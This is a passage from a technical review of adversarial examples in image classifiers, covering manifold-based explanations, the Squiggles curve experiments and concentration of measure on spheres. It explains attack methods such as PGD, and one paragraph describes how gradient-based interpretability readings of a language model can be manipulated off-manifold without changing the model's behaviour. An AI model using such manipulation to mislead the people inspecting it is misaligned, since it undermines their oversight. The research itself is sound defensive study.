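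Location may explain some or all of the excess, because the L2 perturbation and the tangent directions may both be concentrated around the strokes. If all 16 directions were confined to an area of 217 pixels, a random pattern within that area would also have a tangent share of 7.4%.

On average, each of the 16 tangent directions accounts for 0.46% of the perturbation's squared length, and each of the 768 normal directions accounts for 0.12%. If the perturbation follows the network's gradient, the network is about twice as sensitive to an average tangent direction as to an average normal one. The perturbation is mostly normal because there are 48 times as many normal directions. The lower average sensitivity in normal directions fits poorly with the idea that training makes a digit network especially steep off the manifold, although the average could hide a few very steep normal directions.

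### Attacks confined to one part

In a second experiment, Shamir and colleagues confined the whole perturbation to either the tangent or the normal directions by projecting the gradient onto those directions before each step. They raised the L2 budget to 10 and allowed up to 1,000 steps. On MNIST, an unrestricted attack needed an average distance of 1.01, compared with 1.05 for an attack confined to the normal directions and 3.68 for one confined to the tangent directions.

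These distances follow almost entirely from the first experiment, so they add little independent support for the off-manifold view. Suppose the gradient of the outputs is the same everywhere near the image. The shortest successful perturbation then runs along the gradient. If it is R times as long as its tangent part, the tangent part produces 1/R² of the total effect, and an attack confined to the tangent directions needs R times the distance. Shamir and colleagues also ran both experiments on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and this calculation comes close to the measured distances each time.

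| Dataset | R for random noise | R measured | Effect of tangent part, calculated | Effect measured | Tangent-only distance compared with unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 7.4% | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR10 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 3.2% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.3% | 2% | 5.7 times |

So the direction of the gradient explains all three results. The tangent part of a digit's perturbation had a small effect because it was short, and the results give no evidence that the network ignores changes to strokes. By the same calculation, an attack on MNIST confined to 16 random directions should need a distance of about 7, nearly twice what the tangent attack needed.

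At a distance of 3.68, an attack can make visible edits, since opening a loop takes an L2 length of about 4. One tangent attack drew a circle at the top of a 7 to make a 9, and another shortened the top bar of a 7 to make a 1. Shamir and colleagues remark that the first result looks like a 9 to the human eye. If so, its true label has changed and the image is not an adversarial example. The distance of 3.68 then partly measures how far apart real 7s and 9s are.

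A third pair of pictures, for a 1 that becomes an 8, is an exception to the general pattern. The tangent attack changed the width of the line, while the normal attack worked on two black holes, one near the top of the 1 and one near the bottom, where an 8 has its loops. Here the change a person would make to turn a 1 into an 8 appeared off the manifold. Curvature can explain this, because tangent directions contain only very small adjustments of a real 1, and none of these makes holes in a line. A normal part can therefore contain a stroke edit, as it does when a tail is redrawn in a new position.

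In these experiments, "on-manifold" is only approximate, for two reasons. The tangent attack moves along a flat surface that touches the curved manifold at the starting point, and after a distance of 3.68 the two may be far apart. The autoencoder is also imprecise. Its reconstructions of MNIST images were on average 2.1 away from the originals, twice the length of the unrestricted perturbation. (The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.00003, but a distance of 2.1 implies at least 0.0056 per pixel.) If the normal part of the perturbation, about 0.97 long, is at a right angle to the reconstruction error, a typical test digit's distance from its original reconstruction grows only from 2.1 to about 2.3. By this estimate of the manifold, the attacked digit is hardly further away than a clean one, even though the perturbation points away from the manifold.

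### What the stroke edits can show

The tangent parts would look somewhat like strokes even if the perturbations had nothing to do with strokes. Projecting anything onto the tangent directions, even pure noise, gives a combination of the autoencoder's 16 pictures, each of which shows a way a handwritten digit can change. The perturbation determines only how much of each picture is in the combination.

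Bordt and colleagues propose a related hypothesis, that maps of the pixels influencing a network's answer make more sense to people the closer they are to the tangent directions. If this is right, much of the readability comes from the projection itself.

Projection does not determine which stroke changes, or whether the stroke gets lighter or darker. Projected noise should close gaps as often as it opens them, and should darken a 9 exactly where a 7 has no ink only by chance. The match between the edit and the new class is therefore the informative part of these pictures. But Shamir and colleagues did not show projected noise as a control, and used random vectors only to calculate the expected ratio of lengths. They also did not report how often the edit matches the class, and they wrote their descriptions knowing which class the network had predicted. That knowledge matters in cases such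 as the 6 that becomes a 0, since an extra stroke that closes a 6 could also lead to an 8.

A stricter test would attack the same digit towards each of the nine other classes and mix the tangent parts with projections of noise from the same area of the image. People who did not know the target classes would then say which digit each edit leads to, a task where guessing would be right one time in nine.

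The pictures also exaggerate the edits, because Shamir and colleagues stretched each perturbation to the full range from black to white. The tangent part of an average unrestricted perturbation has an L2 length of only about 0.27. Spread evenly over 16 pixels, this is a change of 0.07 per pixel, which would dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.93. Erasing the same pixels takes about 15 times as much. The perturbation of the 8 thus points towards open loops without opening them. (Later experiments test how people read such magnified pictures.)

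Even if the stricter test succeeded and people could name the new class from the tangent part, this would be weak evidence about what fools the network. Along any path on the manifold from the 8s to the 2s, an accurate classifier's output for 2 has to overtake its output for 8, so the tangent part of its gradient must, on average, point towards changes that make an 8 more like a 2. A meaningful stroke edit therefore shows mainly that the network has learned to read digits, and it could appear whatever the network does off the manifold.

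### Why the data leave the normal directions free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that a network's behaviour on the data says almost nothing about its slopes off the manifold. Their subject was gradient maps, which people use to see which pixels an answer depends on. They start with any smooth function f on a manifold of dimension k in a space of dimension D. Near a point on the manifold, choose coordinates so that the first k run along it and the rest are zero on it. Then define

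F(x) = f(x₁, …, xₖ) + vₖ₊₁xₖ₊₁ + … + v_D x_D

The added terms are zero on the manifold, so F equals f there. F's slopes in the remaining directions are the numbers v, which can be anything. Anders and colleagues show how to join such local pieces into one smooth function on the whole space.

For example, suppose a corner pixel is black in every real digit, and we add 1,000 times its brightness to a digit network's output for 7. The network's answers on real digits don't change, but raising that pixel by 0.01 now adds 10 to the output for 7.

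A second theorem applies this to gradient maps. For any classifier with bounded slopes and any chosen picture, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the data manifold but has a gradient map close to that picture. With suitable scaling, the average squared difference is at most k/D, or about 2% when the manifold has k = 16 dimensions and the image space has D = 784.

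Anders and colleagues also did this in practice on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, by retraining networks so that their gradient maps showed the number 42. The maps matched the target with a structural similarity of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. When they projected the maps onto estimated tangent directions, the original and manipulated networks gave similar maps in their examples, and these were less noisy than the unprojected ones. This comparison is the closest thing to the missing control for the stroke edits. Two networks can have very different gradients and still share much of the tangent part, because the data determine that part.

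*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about language models, with a model's internal activations in place of images. Mackey and colleagues study a tool that uses gradients to turn these activations into readable words. They prove that, under certain conditions, changes off the activation manifold can freely alter the tool's readings without affecting the model's ordinary behaviour. They also add a caution, which applies to digits too, that a trained network's off-manifold behaviour is not arbitrary in practice, because regularisation and the limits of what the network can represent both shape it. When they kept only the tangent part of the gradients, the tool worked substantially worse, so the normal part contained something useful.

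The slopes v can also be free without being large. They could all be zero, and then an image could move some distance off the manifold with little effect. Something in training has to make them large.

### What training does to them

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyzed a case in which the steepness is left over from before training. Their network has one hidden layer of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The data lie on a flat subspace through the origin. Training changes a neuron's weights only by adding and subtracting multiples of training images, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value.

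With standard starting weights, they prove that the normal part of the gradient has a length of at least

√(ab / 2)

with high probability. Here a is the share of neurons that are active for the image, and b is the share of the space's dimensions that lie outside the subspace. For a subspace of 16 dimensions out of 784 and half of the neurons active, the bound is 0.49.

A steep gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope may change after a tiny step. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove another theorem, in which they construct a perturbation from the leftover random weights. It raises the input to neurons that count against the network's answer and lowers the input to those that count for it. Its direction is the same for every image with the same answer, and only its length varies. Perturbations may look like noise because they are made of the random numbers the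 network started with.

The second theorem requires far more normal dimensions than neurons. In 784 dimensions, this condition holds only for networks with at most three hidden neurons, whereas the digit classifier of Shamir and colleagues has 256 in each hidden layer. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the bound on the gradient does not require it.

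They therefore propose smaller starting weights, which give smaller normal slopes, and L2 regularisation, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so gradually removes the slopes that remain. To test the effect of the starting weights on digits, they flattened MNIST by projecting every image onto the 32 dimensions in which the set varies most. They then trained a three-layer network, attacked 200 images and repeated this with smaller and smaller starting weights in the first layer. As the starting weights shrank, unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to the normal directions needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. This is good causal evidence that starting weights can create off-manifold weakness, at least for flattened digits.

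The manifold of real digits is curved, so a direction that is normal to it at one digit may be tangent at another, and training then does change the weights in that direction. The method that fits a single flat surface to MNIST estimated 706 dimensions, which leaves only about 78 in which training would not change the weights. Using 78 dimensions instead of 768 reduces the bound on the gradient from 0.49 to 0.16. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

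Always-black pixels remain the clearest case of untouched directions in MNIST. Shamir and colleagues used L2 regularisation in their fully connected digit classifier, but with their stated settings, it would have shrunk the first-layer weights on these pixels by only about 1% over all of training.

In the dimpled manifold model, Shamir and colleagues hold that training builds the steep normal slopes because they are useful, whereas in Melamed and colleagues' proof, training only fails to remove them. Bordt and colleagues found that, under standard training, the gradient becomes less aligned with the data manifold as the network fits the labels more closely. Leftover weights alone would not make the normal slopes grow, so either training builds some of these slopes on curved data or the tangent slopes shrink, but the finding doesn't show which.

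### Transfer between networks

Many perturbations computed for one network also fool others, including networks of a different type or size. Shamir and colleagues list this as the main thing their model does not yet explain. They hope the shape of the manifold, which all the networks share, will explain it.

Leftover random weights make it harder to explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks with independent starting weights would have unrelated normal slopes, and unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles. If the slopes were equally steep, a perturbation made for the first network would move the second one's output only about 4% as much, and in the wrong direction half the time. Perturbations that transfer therefore need a common source, such as the data or the networks' design. One candidate is non-robust features, which are real patterns in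 the images that predict the class but that people don't notice.

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, develop the shared-manifold idea into a theory for two classes. They treat a classifier as the product of two functions. One has a positive or negative sign depending on which class the image is closer to. The other depends on the distance t between the image and the network's estimate of the manifold:

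(r − t) / (r + t)

This factor is 1 on the estimated manifold, falls to zero at a distance r from it, and is negative beyond that, which reverses the network's answer. If two networks have learned roughly the same manifold, a perturbation that moves an image far enough from it reverses both answers. The theory can explain why perturbations made with an inaccurate network still fool an accurate one, since the inaccurate network may have learned the manifold well despite learning the classes badly. Chen and Liu also relate the existence of transferable examples to the manifold's curvature.

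The theory's weakness is that its second factor depends only on distance. Random noise is also almost entirely normal to the manifold, so it should work about as well as a calculated attack of the same length. But Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples as cases that random sampling around an image would rarely find. Chen and Liu prove that networks can approximate the kind of function they propose, but not that training produces it.

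Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disputed the dimpled manifold model in the video *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning (Research Paper Explained)* (2021), soon after the model's first version appeared. Kilcher proposed a rival "stretchy feature model" and published replication code, while stressing that these were personal opinions.

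## Drawn curves that do or do not cross themselves

A person has to judge whether a stroke edit has changed a handwritten digit's true label, because this can't be calculated. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids this problem by using classes that a program can check. Its Squiggles dataset consists of drawn curves, and the classifier has to decide whether each curve crosses itself. The answer depends on the structure of the stroke, much as the difference between a 9 and a 7 depends on whether there is a closed loop.

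### Drawing and labelling a curve

Each image starts as a latent code, a list of random numbers. In SineNet, the variant that most of the experiments use, the code has 1,200 numbers, which describe 300 waves. The pen's position at time t is the sum of these waves:

(x(t), y(t)) = Σᵢ (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the horizontal and vertical sizes of wave i, ωᵢ is its frequency and φᵢ is its starting phase. The program computes the position at 100 moments and joins the points with straight lines. A second variant, Taylor, uses polynomials with 14 coefficients and produces less curvy lines.

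The program then checks whether any of the straight lines cross, which gives the true label. To draw the image, it scales and centres the curve on a 60 by 60 pixel grid and sets each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the nearest of the 100 points. The brightness is 1 at a point, 0.37 one pixel away and 0.02 two pixels away, so all strokes have the same width and nearly the same brightness.

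As on FONTS, an on-manifold attack changes the numbers that generate the drawing instead of its pixels. The changed numbers give 100 new points, and the program checks them for crossings again. Kindermans and Staats therefore didn't have to assume that a small move along the manifold leaves the true label unchanged. They still had to assume that the label stays the same under pixel attacks, because an image with altered pixels generally doesn't correspond to any curve.

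The two classes lie on one connected manifold, because gradually changing the code can turn a curve that doesn't cross itself into one that does. Stutz and colleagues gave each class a separate manifold. Kindermans and Staats object that this is often wrong even for MNIST, where some 7s and 1s are indistinguishable.

### Accuracy and distance to the true boundary

Kindermans and Staats trained the classifier, a standard 34-layer convolutional network called ResNet-34, on 66 million SineNet curves without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of new curves correctly, while always answering "no crossing" would have scored 65.2%. Accuracy fell to 97.95% with about 2 million training curves, and to 89.35% with about 33,000 shown repeatedly. The network trained on 66 million curves also scored 98.72% on Taylor curves, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of SineNet.

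Kindermans and Staats checked whether the remaining mistakes were on difficult curves by estimating each curve's distance to the true class boundary, where a crossing appears or disappears. They ran a PGD attack on the latent code with nine L2 budgets, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest budget at which the true label changed. They used a network trained on Taylor curves to choose the direction of each step, which reduced the risk that the estimate would share the tested network's blind spots.

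About 53% of the ordinary mistakes were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. With an overall error rate of 1.25%, this implies that the network misclassified about 11% of the curves this close to the boundary and 0.6% of the others. A rough calculation from the SineNet formula suggests that a latent change of 0.01875 moves any point on a typical curve by less than a pixel. A curve this close to the boundary might have an end that stops just short of another stroke or only just crosses it, and the strokes are so wide that the two cases look almost the same.

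The measure is an upper bound, because the search may miss a shorter route to the boundary. It depends on the code as well as the picture. Doubling all the wave sizes produces the same image after scaling but changes how far a given step in the code moves the curve. Kindermans and Staats describe the mistakes as harder for people too, but they base this on looking at examples and did not test any readers.

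### Moving the stroke

The on-manifold attack used the same nine budgets but followed the gradient of the network under test. It lowered accuracy the most at a budget of 0.075, though only to 94.8%, and larger budgets lowered it less.

This is unusual, since a larger budget normally makes an attack stronger, but it happens here because the label is recomputed. Suppose a curve ends well short of another stroke. The attack moves the end towards the stroke because this makes the network more likely to output "crossing". If the output switches slightly before the end crosses the stroke, the network is wrong over a narrow range of positions. Once the end has passed through the stroke, the true label is also "crossing", so the network is right again. Moving the end still further makes the crossing easier to see.

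The 94.8% figure probably overstates the network's resistance. PGD alters a curve to make the network reject the original label, so with a large budget it can overshoot the narrow range in which the network is wrong. The figure also uses one budget for all curves. An attacker who chose the best of the nine for each curve would do at least as well and probably better.

The errors that the on-manifold attack found tended to be closer to the true boundary than typical curves, though not as close as ordinary errors. Kindermans and Staats call these errors "somewhat excusable". They acknowledge that a few errors in their experiments were relatively far from the boundary and could count as truly adversarial.

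### Changing the pixels

A PGD attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15 reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, would change each one by 0.0025, less than one step on a 256-level grey scale. The attack worked on both easy and difficult curves, and the misclassified curves were about as far from the true boundary as curves in general. The perturbations focused on meaningful parts of the curve but also covered much of the image with a checkerboard pattern.

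The latent budget of 0.075 and the pixel budget of 0.15 can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Converting both into stroke movements makes the contrast between the attacks larger. By the same rough calculation, a latent change of 0.075 can move a point on a typical curve by two or three pixels. Moving a ten-pixel piece of stroke sideways by just one pixel changes the image by about 3.1 in L2, about 20 times the pixel budget. So the network usually withstood stroke movements that could change the image far more than the pixel attack did.

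By the same conversion, the pixel attack's budget of 0.15 could move the same piece of stroke by only about 0.04 of a pixel, which is too little for a real stroke edit. The experiment therefore shows that a network can be easy to fool without any visible change to the stroke, but it doesn't show whether a pixel attack with a large enough budget would edit strokes.

### Thickening the manifold with noise

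If pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, training on images around the manifold should make them less effective. Kindermans and Staats therefore added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. They credit the method to *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which used it as an alternative to adversarial training that takes less computation. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes.

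They conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks. That figure is the relative reduction in the error rate under attack, which fell from 87.14% to 7.16%. The drop is strong evidence that most of the weakness could be fixed without changing the task or the network's design, but the balloon is not the only possible explanation for it.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer one that doesn't involve a manifold. Suppose that the network's decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d. Noise with standard deviation σ then carries the image across the boundary with probability

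μ = Φ(−d / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For d = 0.15 and σ = 0.08, this probability is 3%. A network with a flat boundary that misreads fewer than 3% of the noisy copies of a curve will therefore withstand every attack of length 0.15 on the clean curve. Learning to read noisy curves is enough to produce the robustness that Kindermans and Staats observed. Ford and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs come close to this formula, although their boundaries are not exactly flat.

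The balloon is also misleading about where the training images lie. The noise has an expected length of 0.08 × 60 = 4.8, and in so many dimensions its length hardly varies. Nearly all noisy copies of a curve therefore lie in a thin shell about 4.8 from it, and practically none lie within 0.15, where the attacked images are. Noise training must work by making the network's response less steep, so that its answer also holds inside the shell.

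This still fits the off-manifold view. A curve's image depends only on the coordinates of its 100 points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions. On average, at least 94% of the noise's squared length is therefore normal to the manifold, and the training mainly flattens the response in those directions. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* instead adds noise mainly along estimated manifold directions, because it aims for stability under natural variation rather than attack.

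After noise training, the perturbations also lost their checkerboard pattern and concentrated on a meaningful part of the curve. Kindermans and Staats used the drawing program to split these perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and found that most of the power still came from the off-manifold part. They give no figure for the on-manifold share, which would be at most 200/3,600, or 5.6%, by chance alone.

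A perturbation can thus be concentrated on the right part of a stroke without matching any way that stroke could move. Dimming the point where two strokes meet, for example, might make a crossing harder for the network to detect, but it would take the image off the manifold, because the program never draws a faded crossing. This is another reason to be cautious about the stroke-like pictures that Shamir and colleagues obtained from digits.

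### More pixels

Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiments at 120 by 120 pixels. This leaves the curves and their latent codes unchanged but adds 10,800 dimensions to the pixel space.

| Accuracy | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Strongest on-manifold attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Noise training, pixel attack of 0.15 | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Noise training, same attack strength per pixel | 92.84% (length 0.15) | 88.52% (length 0.30) |

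At finer resolution, the network became more accurate and harder to fool along the manifold, probably because the strokes are thinner relative to the picture and small gaps are easier to see. When trained without noise, it also became easier to fool with a pixel attack. These opposite effects on robustness are hard to explain if pixel attacks are essentially stroke edits.

With noise training, robustness improved against an attack of the same total length, but was slightly worse against an attack with the same average change per pixel, which is twice as long because there are four times as many pixels. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to keep working as images get larger, because the volume around the manifold grows too quickly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make much the same argument about codimension.

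### From drawn curves to handwriting

The rendering makes the Squiggles manifold much narrower than the manifold of handwriting. A real pen leaves lighter and darker stretches of ink, so fading part of a stroke can be an ordinary variation in a digit, but it takes a Squiggles image off the manifold by construction. Scanned digits also contain noise that could mask a perturbation of 0.15. Just rounding a 60 by 60 image to 256 grey levels can move it by up to 0.12.

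The almost unlimited training data may also partly explain the small number of on-manifold errors, since Stutz and colleagues found fewer such errors on FONTS as the training set grew. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found many such errors in a smaller network, ResNet18, which they trained on 0.5 million computer-drawn pictures of three-dimensional objects. They searched for slightly different camera settings within the training range. For 71% of the images that the network had classified correctly, they found a nearby view that it misclassified, with an average change of 1.83% in camera position.

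That network was only about 75% accurate, so it already made many errors. But Madan and colleagues also tested networks with over 99% accuracy on simple artificial data. They could fool these networks within the training distribution for nearly every point until the training set became very large. For data with 500 dimensions, 10 million training points were not enough to prevent this. They report that their search, which doesn't use gradients, finds errors in low-dimensional data that PGD misses, so a similar search might also find more errors among the Squiggles.

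Noise training is less effective on photographs, where data are limited. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, which leaves many errors for an attack to find. On MNIST, a network can be robust to attacks and still be less robust to noise than an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network to withstand PGD attacks, and it classified 78.2% of images with noise of standard deviation 0.3 correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

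## Errors on the manifold itself: the two-spheres experiment

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute adversarial examples to the many directions that lead off the data manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem with only one such direction. The networks trained on it still had adversarial examples, and these lay exactly on the manifold of the correct class.

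### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each data point is a list of 500 numbers instead of an image. Points at a distance of 1 from the origin belong to one class and points at a distance of 1.3 belong to the other, so the class manifolds are two concentric spheres. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in 500-dimensional space, so its codimension is 1. The task is easy in principle, because a classifier only has to add up the squares of the 500 numbers and check whether the total is 1 or 1.69.

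Gilmer and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points from the spheres. It then classified 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, without error.

The attack was a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original distance from the origin after every step, so the point never leaves its sphere. Every point on the inner sphere belongs to the inner class, so the true label is known without a human reader or a generative model.

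Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the nearest point of the other class is 0.3 away. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, so a typical point was much closer to an error than to any other point in the sample.

A straight step of 0.18 between two points on a sphere of radius 1 has (0.18/2)², or 0.8%, of its squared length along the radius, so the set-up made the perturbations almost entirely tangent to the sphere. A random perturbation would also have about 99.8% of its squared length tangent, since 499 of the 500 directions run along the sphere. The experiment shows that on-manifold adversarial examples can exist close to typical points, but it can't establish whether an attack would tend to find them rather than off-manifold ones.

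With 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack stopped finding errors after enough training, although a failed attack doesn't prove that there are none. But with 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

### How a network can be wrong in so few places

A simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, shows how this happens. After a suitable rotation of the axes, its decision boundary is the set of points where

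α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The z's are the point's coordinates and the α's are numbers the network learns. The network classifies every point correctly if every α lies between 0.59 (1/1.69) and 1. If α₁ is 1.2, the inner point with z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere gives a total of 1.2, and the network wrongly assigns it to the outer sphere. A random inner point spreads its squared length over all 500 coordinates, so its total is close to the average of the α's, and values that are too high and too low cancel out.

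This network learned a perfect set of α's when it had unlimited training data. When it was trained on a million points, at least 325 of its 500 α's were outside the correct range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random samples. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell further, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which hardly depends on such rare points.

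### Concentration of measure

The bound that Gilmer and colleagues proved relies on a property of high-dimensional spheres. Archimedes showed that on an ordinary globe, slices of equal thickness have equal surface area. So if the radius is 1, the height of a random point above or below the equator is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

In higher dimensions, random points on a sphere lie closer to the equator. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n. In 500 dimensions, a point's typical distance from the equator is √(1/500), or about 0.045, and 95% of the sphere lies within 0.09 of the equator. The choice of poles is arbitrary, so the same is true of every equator.

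One half of the sphere, together with every point within 0.1 of it, covers about 99% of the sphere, because most of the other half lies just across the equator. Any other region that contains half of the sphere would grow at least as much if extended by the same distance. This effect is called concentration of measure. In some high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any region that is not too small.

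### From error rate to distance

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a network misclassifies. The derivation then has three steps:

1. For a given μ, the errors are as far as possible from the average point when they form a single cap around one pole. Gilmer and colleagues take this from a 1977 theorem by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.
2. In high dimensions, the height of a random point has nearly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap with share μ therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.
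3. Random points have an average height of zero, so their average distance to the cap is about the height at which it begins.

The average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

For n = 500, an average distance of 0.1 is possible with an error rate of 1.3%. A distance of 0.2 requires an error rate of no more than about 4 in a million, and 0.3 requires about 1 in 100 billion.

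The bound holds for any kind of classifier, but only if it makes errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes the result as covering even an optimal classifier, which would make no errors on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres that also withstands attacks. It adds that a nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere. This happens because two random outer points are about 1.84 apart, while an outer point and a random inner point are only about 1.64 apart.

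Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 networks of three designs, from the squaring network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the maximum that the bound allows, so the error rate explains the distance well in this range.

The bound doesn't fully explain the first network's vulnerability. The network made no errors on 10 million inner points, so its error rate is probably below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the bound says the average distance to the nearest error could be 0.22 or more. The attack found errors at 0.18, so the network was more vulnerable than its error rate required.

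### Spheres with as many dimensions as digits

The argument weakens quickly when there are fewer dimensions. In n dimensions, the share of a sphere above height h is exactly

∫ₕ¹ (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2) dt ÷ ∫₋₁¹ (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2) dt

Solving this for h shows where a cap of a given size begins, as a fraction of the radius. A sphere in 14 dimensions has a 13-dimensional surface, which matches one of the nearest-neighbour estimates for MNIST. A sphere in 153 dimensions has a 152-dimensional surface, which matches the much higher diffusion-model estimate for the digit 9.

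| Share of the sphere in the cap | 500 dimensions | 153 dimensions | 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| One millionth | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

The bounds on a cap's size in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) agree with the bottom row. For both 500 and 14 dimensions, they place the share of the sphere above the listed height between roughly 0.4 and 1.3 millionths.

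In 500 dimensions, the straight-line distance from a point on the equator to a cap that holds one millionth of the sphere is only 0.21. In 14 dimensions, the distance to a cap that holds the same fraction is 1.09, not much less than the typical distance of 1.41 between two random points. Reaching an error that far away would not be a small change. Even a cap that holds 1% of the 14-dimensional sphere is 0.62 from the equator.

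If digits resemble the 14-dimensional case, the bound gives little information about small stroke edits unless errors are common. It would give more with 153 dimensions. But digits do not lie on a round sphere, and errors can be much closer if the manifold is narrow in some directions.

### Error regions among real digits

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST by looking for a region that contains 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the others. They used a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut through pixel space, and made the cut perpendicular to the direction in which digits vary most. The average digit was an L2 distance of 6.59 from this region, farther than the 4 needed to open a loop.

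An ordinary convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the nearest error was only about 1.3 away on average. The robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated average distance of 5.0. The true distance may be smaller because attacks can miss the nearest error. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the error rate does not determine how easy a digit network is to fool.

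A second half-space, cut across a direction in which digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance from them was just 0.084. Directions with almost no variation lead off the manifold, or nearly so. A network can therefore misclassify almost no digits and still have errors very close to almost every digit, if the errors lie in such directions. This fits the off-manifold view better than the two-spheres explanation.

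*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) later used a general version of the bound, which applies to any distribution of data, to measure the limits on robustness to all attacks within a norm budget. It expanded each set of errors to include every point from which such an attack could reach an error. The smallest share of the data that this expanded set can contain, for a given error rate, limits how robust a classifier with that error rate can be.

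On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and an error rate of about 1%, the best error region from an earlier search left 7.24% of the digits open to attack. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, reduced this to 1.75% with a better search. Their error region already contained 1.25% of the test digits, so the attack added only half a percentage point. They conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing image classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples.

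This is strong evidence that the distribution of digits does not force a network with 1% errors to be easy to fool. It doesn't show that training could produce a network with 1% errors that is hard to fool, because real errors do not all fall on one side of a flat cut. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses part of this objection by considering only error regions where the images have uncertain labels. On CIFAR10, this lowered the estimated limit on robustness below the 90% that concentration alone would allow. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that concentration explains practical adversarial examples "likely not by itself".

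### Noisy images and perfect classifiers

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge the gap on MNIST but argue that the result may still matter more widely, because a sphere resembles a Gaussian cloud of data and because image classifiers make errors on pictures with heavy noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues developed the second point. The noisy copies of an image form a Gaussian cloud in the full pixel space. If a network misclassifies a share μ of them, at least half of the copies lie within a distance d of an error, where d is given by the flat-boundary formula, μ = Φ(−d / σ). This holds whatever the shape of the boundary. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it a distance of 5.54. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of them are within 0.23 of an error. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this limit.

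The relevant dimension here is the number of pixel values, no matter how few dimensions the data manifold has. The result helps explain why errors surround real images in pixel space. But the noisy copies are off the manifold, so the result gives no reason to expect perturbations that change a digit's strokes.

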